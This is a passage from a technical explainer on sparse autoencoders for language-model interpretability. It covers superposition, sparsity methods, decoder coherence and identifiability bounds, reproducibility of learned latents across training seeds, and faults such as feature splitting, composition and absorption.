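# Orthogonality and feature diversity in sparse autoencoders for language models

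## Sparse autoencoders and the features they learn

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the language model as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned set of thousands or millions. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept that a person could name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. In practice, many directions overlap. Some nearly repeat one another, and some blend two concepts that also occur separately. Researchers have tried to reduce the overlap by pushing the directions towards orthogonality (right angles to one another) and by dividing them into groups. It is harder to tell whether an SAE with less overlap gives a truer or more useful picture of the language model than to tell whether the overlap has gone down.

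### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, this list has 4,096 entries, so each activation vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers usually train SAEs on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but they also train them on the output of single components.

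Interpreting such a vector one entry at a time sometimes works when each entry is the output of a single neuron, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is even less reason to interpret single entries in the residual stream, because no operation there favors the coordinate axes over other directions.

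A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, and under this hypothesis each feature has a direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with *n*. Features whose directions are only almost orthogonal interfere, since one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours. If most features are absent most of the time, they rarely interfere, and the interference does little harm.

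In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a small network trained to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. They varied how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

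That is a toy example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise without superposition. Bricken's team worked out a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. SAEs need only part of the hypothesis to be true, namely that an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions out of many.

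### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write *x* for an activation vector with *n* entries. An SAE has *m* hidden units, with *m* usually much larger than *n*, and two parts:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

The encoder multiplies *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset (the bias), and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, *f(x)*, is a list of *m* nonnegative activation values, one for each hidden unit. The decoder has a direction for each hidden unit, stored as a column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. It multiplies each direction by the unit's activation value, then adds up the results and its own bias to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

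Many papers call the hidden units "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) calls them "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the language model supposedly has. The distinction matters for judging overlap because a latent is meant to capture a feature but can fail to do so. The full set of decoder directions is called the dictionary.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which in its general form is

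$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The squared distance between *x* and *x̂* penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The term *S* grows as the code becomes less sparse, so it penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Without pressure towards sparsity, infinitely many combinations of latents can reproduce the same vector when there are more latents than dimensions. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, note that an SAE could then reconstruct its inputs without separating anything meaningful.

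In a small example, activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its weights, and all biases are zero. For the activation *x* = (3, 4.5), the encoder computes 3, 4.5 and 5.4 before applying σ. If σ keeps only the largest value, then *f* = (0, 0, 5.4), and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). One latent is active, so L0 on this token is 1. The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

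The code (3, 4.5, 0) reproduces *x* exactly but uses two latents. If *S* is the sum of the activation values and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63 for the one-latent code and 0.75 for the exact code. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.144 and 0.075, so the exact code has the lower loss.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The SAEs of 2023 used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the activation values. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained theirs this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), as did Bricken's team. Researchers want to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They use L1 as a substitute.

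The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming any sparser by shrinking all its activation values and lengthening its decoder directions to match. The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Second, the penalty causes shrinkage, which means that every active latent comes out too weak. If a single latent should have the value *a*, the value that minimises (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *a* − λ/2.

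TopK removes the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, first released in 2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues kept the *k* largest values on each token and set the rest to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses L0 directly, and the main loss is reconstruction error alone. But *k* is the same for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent.

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled the latent values from a batch of tokens and kept the largest, for an average of *k* per token. With two tokens and *k* = 2, for instance, one token might use three latents and the other only one. In a trained SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's code no longer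 depends on the other tokens in the batch. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK in both language models they tested, and it has become a common baseline for newer designs.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, illustrate the advantage with a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but also reduces the genuine activations by the same amount. JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient near the threshold so that gradient descent still works. One drawback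 is that experimenters have to search for the λ that gives the desired L0, although *Gemma Scope 2* avoids this with a penalty centred on a target value.

### Explained variance, dead latents and scale

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compute it by comparing the SAE's error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average activation x̄:

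$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

SAEs often explain a high share of the variance. *HobbyLM* (2026), which describes a family of small language models, reports an SAE with 12,288 latents that explains 97.5 to 98.4% of the variance with only 32 active on each token.

Reconstructions with high explained variance can still harm the language model's predictions, because a small error can affect information the model uses. So researchers also substitute *x̂* for *x* inside the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The resulting prediction loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which uses the damage from deleting the activations entirely as its baseline.

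Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Gao's team counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% could die without countermeasures. An earlier SAE from Anthropic had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Bricken's team had periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao's team instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In their largest SAE, 7% of latents were dead.

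By 2026 developers were releasing SAEs in bulk. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven of Alibaba's language models, with a separate TopK SAE for every layer. Its dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token, and almost all of the SAEs have a negligible number of dead latents. *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers Google's Gemma 3 models, has dictionaries of up to a million latents. For comparison, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely in 2023 had 4,096.

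### How a latent gets its meaning

Training does not label the latents, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. To label a latent, they run a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages have in common.

Bricken and colleagues were unusually careful in testing a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution while the model ran, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. This second test matters because a latent can reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use.

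Nobody can label a million latents by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a model writes a description of a latent from sample passages, then uses it to predict the latent's activity on other text. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Their latents scored higher than single neurons on average, but the difference shrank to almost nothing in the last layer. Individual scores were uneven. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one labelled as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11.

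Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the label "stop" still scores highly for it. A label based on passages where a latent is active also gives little information about where it is inactive. In a random sample, the Arabic latent was not active on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic latent was active in exactly those places.

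### No term for distinctness

Cosine similarity measures how much two decoder directions overlap, using the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. For directions of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the worked example, latents 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0, while latent 3 has 0.6 with latent 1 and 0.8 with latent 2. Some overlap is unavoidable once a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, but the standard losses have no explicit term for it.

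If two latents have identical directions, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty depend only on the sum of their activation values. When both are active on the same token, TopK and JumpReLU count two latents where one would be enough, but there is no extra count if they are active on different tokens. Training then discourages the duplicate only indirectly, because its place in the dictionary could have gone to something the SAE still reconstructs badly.

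Sparsity can even favour overlap. Suppose that the language model in the example has just two features, "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1). Latent 3 is then a blend of the two, "red square", a fault known as composition. With λ at 0.1, using this latent gives a lower loss than the exact code built from the real features. Barez and colleagues also warn that latents can duplicate one another, or absorb one another, so that a general latent stays inactive wherever a more specific one includes its direction. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents and *k* = 1 could fill the space so densely that a single latent always matches the input. Such an SAE would have perfect reconstruction and sparsity, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

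## Orthogonality and coherence in a dictionary of directions

### Directions, activity and encoder weights

"Orthogonal" can describe three things about an SAE's latents. Most often it means that their decoder directions are at right angles, so the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction has no component along the vector that another adds. It can also mean that two latents are never active on the same token. Activation values are never negative, so the average product of two latents' values is zero only if the latents are never active together. Finally, it can describe the latents' encoder weights, the rows of *W*<sub>enc</sub>.

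In an SAE with two latents, any two of these three properties can hold without the third. The three small SAEs below all reconstruct their inputs perfectly, so reconstruction error is no reason to prefer one over another.

| Decoder directions | Encoder weights | Inputs | Active latents allowed | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | Both latents are active on (1, 1) |
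| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | Encoder weights have cosine similarity −0.45 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0, 1.25) | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | Decoder directions have cosine similarity 0.6 |

In the last row, the encoder computes 0.6 and 1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). The SAE keeps only the 1, so the second decoder direction alone reproduces the input. The decoder directions overlap even though the encoder weights are at right angles and the latents are never active together.

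In trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions tend to activate similarly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents across two SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the two latents activated. Decoder similarity also takes less compute to measure than activation similarity because it needs no text, and most measures of overlap use it alone.

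### The Gram matrix and its summaries

The Gram matrix lists the similarity of every pair of decoder directions. If each direction has length 1, it is

$$G = W_{dec}^{\top} W_{dec}$$

and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the cosine similarity of latents *i* and *j*. For the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

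In an orthogonal dictionary, the matrix of inner products between directions would have zeros everywhere off the diagonal. A dictionary with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, so researchers summarize the matrix with a single number.

Worst-pair coherence is the largest absolute value off the diagonal, here 0.8. It comes from the older field of sparse recovery, where Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, calls it mutual coherence. Mean squared coherence is the average of the squared entries off the diagonal. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, define it for *m* directions *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>m</sub> as

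$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

In the example, the mean squared cosine similarity is (0 + 0.36 + 0.64)/3 = 0.33, and its square root, the root-mean-square similarity, is 0.58. A latent's nearest-neighbour similarity is its highest cosine similarity to any other latent. For the three latents, these values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.73.

These summaries can give very different results. If half of 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions are replaced with exact copies of the other half, half the dictionary becomes redundant. The root-mean-square similarity rises only from 0.0208 to 0.0212, because each latent has one duplicate and is nearly orthogonal to more than 65,000 other latents. The average nearest-neighbour similarity rises to 1. Worst-pair coherence also rises to 1, but it would do so with even a single duplicated pair.

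The measures also differ on opposite directions. A pair with cosine similarity −1 has the maximum worst-pair coherence but doesn't raise the nearest-neighbour similarity, which keeps the sign. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that such pairs are common in trained dictionaries. Because activation values can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent movement both ways along one line, so neither is redundant.

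### 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions

Miller's team used an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. A space can't have more mutually orthogonal directions than dimensions, so at least 63,232 of the latents must overlap with at least one other latent.

The Welch bound gives the least overlap possible, and it follows from the Gram matrix in a few steps. Write *m* for the number of directions and *n* for the number of dimensions. The eigenvalues of *G* add up to *m*, because every diagonal entry is 1, and at most *n* of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those *n* are all equal to *m*/*n*, which makes it *m*²/*n*. That sum is also the sum of all the squared entries of *G*. Subtracting the *m* ones on the diagonal and dividing by the *m*(*m* − 1) remaining entries gives

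$$\text{mean squared coherence} \;\geq\; \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}$$

For Gemma-2-2B this is 63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535), or about 0.00042. The root-mean-square similarity is therefore at least 0.0205, which corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees. The maximum can't be below the root-mean-square, so worst-pair coherence is also at least 0.0205.

Random directions come very close to this floor on average. The squared cosine between two of them averages 1/*n*, so their root-mean-square similarity is 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or 0.0208. A random direction is much more similar to its nearest neighbour. Its cosines with the 65,535 other directions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0208, and the largest is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.09. By the same reasoning, the most similar of all 2.1 billion pairs has a cosine of about 0.13.

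*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) measured the mean absolute cosine similarity between directions in SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions. The average was 0.043 when 40 latents were active per token and about 0.035 when 320 were, compared with 0.035 expected for random directions. By this measure, the directions in a standard SAE are nearly as orthogonal as random ones.

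But an average over all pairs can hide very close neighbours. One possible cause is a feature that varies continuously instead of being on or off. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, and the SAEs covered it with latents at neighbouring angles. If 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, each is 15 degrees from its nearest neighbours, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.97. It is unclear whether this happens much in language models. When the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

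The mean absolute similarity also depends on L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in synthetic data with a known number of active features, the similarity was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched that number, because latents mixed several features when L0 was too low or too high. When two SAEs have different L0, it is therefore hard to attribute a difference in their mean absolute similarity to their designs.

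### When a sparse code is unique

When directions overlap, the same vector can be built from different sets of latents, which makes its interpretation ambiguous. In the example with three directions, the code (3, 4.5, 0) reproduces *x* = (3, 4.5) exactly. So does (0, 0.5, 5), since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 4.5). The first code describes the input as red and square, and the second as "red square" with a little extra "square". Both use two latents, but an L1 penalty would favour the second because its values add up to 5.5 instead of 7.5.

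A sparse code is identifiable if no other code that is equally sparse gives the same vector. The classical guarantee, which both Lu and Miller's team restate, uses only the worst-pair coherence μ. If a code has *K* active latents and

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other code with *K* or fewer active latents reproduces the same vector.

Suppose that two such codes exist. Their difference involves at most 2*K* latents, and the sum of those latents' directions, weighted by the differences, is zero. Let *w* be the largest absolute difference, and call the latent where it occurs *j*. The other latents, of which there are at most 2*K* − 1, must cancel *w* along *j*'s direction, but each contributes at most μ*w*. So (2*K* − 1)μ must be at least 1. The condition on *K* makes it less than 1, which is a contradiction.

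At the Welch floor of 0.0205, the guarantee allows at most 24 active latents, while SAEs often use 25 to 130. That limit is the highest possible, because it assumes that every pair in the dictionary is as far apart as the bound permits. The limit falls to 4 for random directions, whose worst pair is at 0.13, and to 1 for any dictionary that contains a pair at 0.8. Miller's team kept 20 latents active, and the guarantee would cover that many only if the worst pair stayed below 1/39, or about 0.026.

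The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an SAE that violates it may still have unique codes. The exact criterion uses the spark, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary. Codes with *K* active latents are always unique if and only if the spark exceeds 2*K*. In 2,304 dimensions, random directions have a spark of 2,305 with probability 1, so their codes are unique up to 1,152 active latents, compared with the 4 guaranteed by the sufficient condition. However, computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through combinations of directions, which is infeasible at this size. The criterion also assumes exact reconstruction, whereas an SAE leaves an error, and several quite different codes may fit equally well within that error.

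No guarantee that relies on coherence alone and holds for every vector can go far beyond the square-root limit. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) gives the example of a dictionary that combines single spikes with sine waves. In 2,304 dimensions, no spike and wave have a similarity above 1/48, yet 48 evenly spaced spikes add up to exactly the same vector as 48 waves.

Weaker guarantees exclude such contrived vectors. Tropp assumes an evenly spread dictionary with fairly low coherence, active latents drawn at random, and activation values with no special relation to one another. The sparsest code is then almost certainly unique, even when the number of active latents is nearly proportional to the dimension. As a rule of thumb, *Two are better than one* (2011) puts the limit on active latents at 1/μ² for such probabilistic guarantees, while worst-case guarantees require fewer than 1/μ. For random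 directions in Gemma-2-2B's space, that raises the limit to around 60, which is in the range that SAEs use. But the features in a sentence are not drawn at random. Citations come with dates and surnames, for example, and related features are the most likely to have similar directions.

Nelson and colleagues tried to avoid both the worst case and the random draw by testing only combinations that occur. Their starting point is the restricted isometry property, under which the length of a reconstruction stays close to the length of its code:

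$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert W_{dec}\, z \rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The classical version requires this for every possible sparse code *z*, while theirs requires it only for sets formed by combining the latents active on two actual inputs. If two SAEs satisfy this requirement, reconstruct accurately, and have latents that are active in sufficiently varied combinations, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, apart from order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Near-duplicate latents weaken the guarantee even if they are never active on the same input, because combining the latents from two inputs can put both in the same set.

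### Retraining with another seed

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has identified them. An indirect check is whether a second training run finds the same latents. Each run starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If two seeds give different dictionaries from the same data, at most one of the dictionaries can be the true list of features.

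Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one component of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Since latents have no natural order, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent with one in the other SAE to maximise the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on decoder directions and once on encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15.

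Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. After they trained seven more, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents and different seeds shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

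Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to definite articles and other words typical of legal language, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same latent.

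A larger experiment suggests that the disagreement is partly about how to divide the same space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This count is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries were half the size of theirs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

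The unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them also damaged reconstruction less than removing stable latents, even though Gerasimov's team removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. But the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. Latents covering the circle in Michaud's toy data would behave this way, since rotating them all by a few degrees would cover the circle just as well.

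### Weight regularization

If training leaves too much freedom, an extra constraint might remove some of it. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights (L2 regularization). The decoder directions had a fixed length of 1, so in effect the penalty applied only to the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with and without the penalty, using three seeds and 40, 80, 150 or 320 active latents.

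The proportion of shared latents, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, rose from under 2% to about 35%. That proportion counts only live latents, and the penalty left most of the dictionary dead. At 40 active latents, the unregularized SAE had 16,384 live latents and the regularized one had 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Smaller dictionaries also tend to share a larger proportion of their latents, even without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook did not train the obvious control, an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, but they suspect it would learn largely similar features.

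More orthogonal directions can't explain the improvement in agreement, at least at 40 active latents, where the mean absolute similarity among live latents was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it. At 320 active latents, similarity fell from 0.035 to 0.028 with the penalty, below the level for random directions, but agreement improved by a large amount at every setting.

The penalty also had some practical benefit. Jedryszek and Crook added single decoder directions to the model's activations as it generated text, and a language model judged whether the text moved towards the latent's labelled concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13.0% with the regularized one. However, these figures exclude latents without a valid label, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularized SAE and none of those sampled from the ordinary one.

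### The same dictionary, different codes

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary would not determine which latents are active on a given token. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, for every encoder there is another that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore measured agreement between codes as well as between dictionaries.

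They used several seeds to train SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. They compared a TopK SAE with three modifications, each building on the one before. AbsTopK allows negative activation values, so one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. iSAE adds a penalty on overlap among the 80 latents that respond most strongly to an input. iSAE-ME replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

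| SAE | Overlap among strongest latents | Similarity of matched decoder directions | Agreement of active latents, own encoder | Agreement of active latents, separate solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

Agreement is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. At 0.398, the two SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents. The overlap column gives the average sum of a latent's squared similarities to the other 79. Random directions would give about 0.10, so the strongest latents in an ordinary SAE overlap almost twice as much as expected by chance.

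The penalty removed most of that excess, but agreement between the SAEs' own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526. Agreement rose only when Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm that computed the codes from the dictionary. The more orthogonal dictionary did make the codes better determined, but the trained encoder did not benefit. In DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised agreement for both the encoder and the algorithm. In the Pythia results, the largest gain in agreement came from allowing negative values, which left the overlap unchanged.

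Other work also suggests that the encoder contributes to the problem. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, on the grounds that separate weights give training runs more ways to drift apart. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) drops the linear encoder and solves for the best sparse code of each input throughout training. It recovered known dictionaries almost perfectly in synthetic data and gave more consistent results across seeds in real vision and language models. The synthetic result alone is weak evidence, since iSAE-ME also reached near-perfect agreement on synthetic data but did worse than plain TopK on Pythia.

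Agreement between runs is necessary for finding the true features, but not sufficient. If "red" and "square" often occur together, the same sparsity pressure acts on every run, and all of them may learn a single "red square" feature.

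## Feature splitting, composition and absorption

Two latents with similar decoder directions may be duplicates, they may split one feature between them, or one of them may combine features that should be separate. Researchers distinguish four such faults, but they can't tell which one is present from cosine similarity alone.

| Fault | Features in the language model | Latents in the SAE |
|---|---|---|
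| Exact duplication | "ends in -ing" | Two latents for "ends in -ing" |
| Splitting | "starts with L" | One latent for capital L and one for lower-case l |
| Composition | "red" and "square", each of which also occurs alone | A latent for "red square" |
| Absorption | "starts with S" and "short", which always occurs with it | A "short" latent that includes the "starts with S" direction, and a "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short" |

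*Beyond Sparsity* (Pan, Wang and Lei) gives an example of duplication, in which two latents in one dictionary have the same label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two latents that split the letter L between them in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because a person can easily recognise both latents and use them together. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *C²R* that splitting wastes latents and hides the broad concept that the model uses. Who is right depends on whether the model has a single "starts with L" feature or treats the two cases separately.

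Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature (the parent) is present whenever another (the child) is. For example, "starts with S" is present whenever the word is "short". Red and square don't form a hierarchy, because a red object can have any shape. If an SAE had a latent for every S-word and none for the letter, "starts with S" would have split. In absorption, a general latent for the letter remains, but it fails to activate on some S-words, such as "short". Anyone who looked at the passages where this latent is most active would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect these exceptions.

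The "red square" case is harder to classify because it depends on which features the language model has. An SAE with a "red square" latent may not activate its "red" latent on red squares, which looks exactly like absorption. If the model represents only "red" and "square", the merged direction is their sum and the fault is composition. But the model might also have a separate feature for red squares, perhaps because they appear in a logo. That feature would be a child of "red" and should have its own latent, and the only fault would be that this latent also includes the "red" direction. Nobody has a list of the model's features, so classifying a real latent often takes some guesswork.

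Having too few latents can also cause a sparse autoencoder to mix features, which is known as hedging. Composition and absorption come from the pressure towards sparsity, so they can occur even in a dictionary with enough latents for every feature.

### Why sparsity rewards overlap

Let *p* and *c* be orthogonal features of length 1, and suppose both are present in the activation *x* = *p* + *c*. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs *x* perfectly when both latents have a value of 1, so L0 and the L1 penalty are both 2. A single merged latent with direction (*p* + *c*)/√2 also reconstructs *x* perfectly, with a value of √2. This reduces L0 to 1 and the L1 penalty to 1.41. The merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with *p*.

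Features also differ in strength. If *p* has strength *a* and *c* has strength *b*, then

$$\text{L1 saved by merging} = a + b - \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity with } p = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 8, merging reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.94, nearly the whole penalty for a separate *p* latent. The merged latent's cosine similarity with *p* is only 0.12. Merging a weak feature into a strong one that it accompanies therefore adds little to the penalty, and the merger is barely visible in the decoder directions.

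Composition lowers the sparsity penalty, but because "red" and "square" also occur alone, the SAE needs three latents instead of two. The encoder must also keep these latents from activating together. With *p* = (1, 0) and *c* = (0, 1), encoder weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) keep the two single-feature latents inactive when both features are present. The merged latent has weights (√2, √2) and a bias of −√2, so it activates only when both are present.

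Absorption makes the SAE's codes sparser without adding a third latent or worsening reconstruction. The child feature never occurs without its parent, so the child's latent can include the parent's direction as well as its own, and the parent's latent can stay off whenever the child is present.

Jin and colleagues, who propose a penalty on similar latents, first prove that ordinary training prefers this arrangement. Let *z*<sub>p</sub> and *z*<sub>c</sub> be the strengths of the parent and child on one input, and move a share α of the parent's strength to the child's latent. The total activation is then lower than with separate latents:

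$$(1-\alpha)\,z_p + \sqrt{(\alpha z_p)^2 + z_c^2} \;<\; z_p + z_c$$

The square root is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs α*z*<sub>p</sub> and *z*<sub>c</sub>, so it is less than their sum. Any transfer therefore lowers the L1 penalty. Under TopK, a transfer helps only when α reaches 1, because the parent's latent then becomes inactive and another latent can take its place among the *k*. With a smaller α, both latents stay active.

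The lemma assumes that reconstruction is equally good either way. A single fixed direction can achieve that only if the ratio of parent to child strength stays the same across inputs. The inequality also becomes an equality when *z*<sub>c</sub> is zero, so it gives no reason to expect an SAE to learn exact duplicates.

### How merged latents crowd out rare features

Besides being hard to interpret, a merged latent takes up a place in the dictionary. Suppose an SAE has only three latents and the model has three orthogonal features, "red", "square" and the much rarer "Latin". The SAE could learn one latent for each, or it could leave out "Latin" and use the third latent for "red square".

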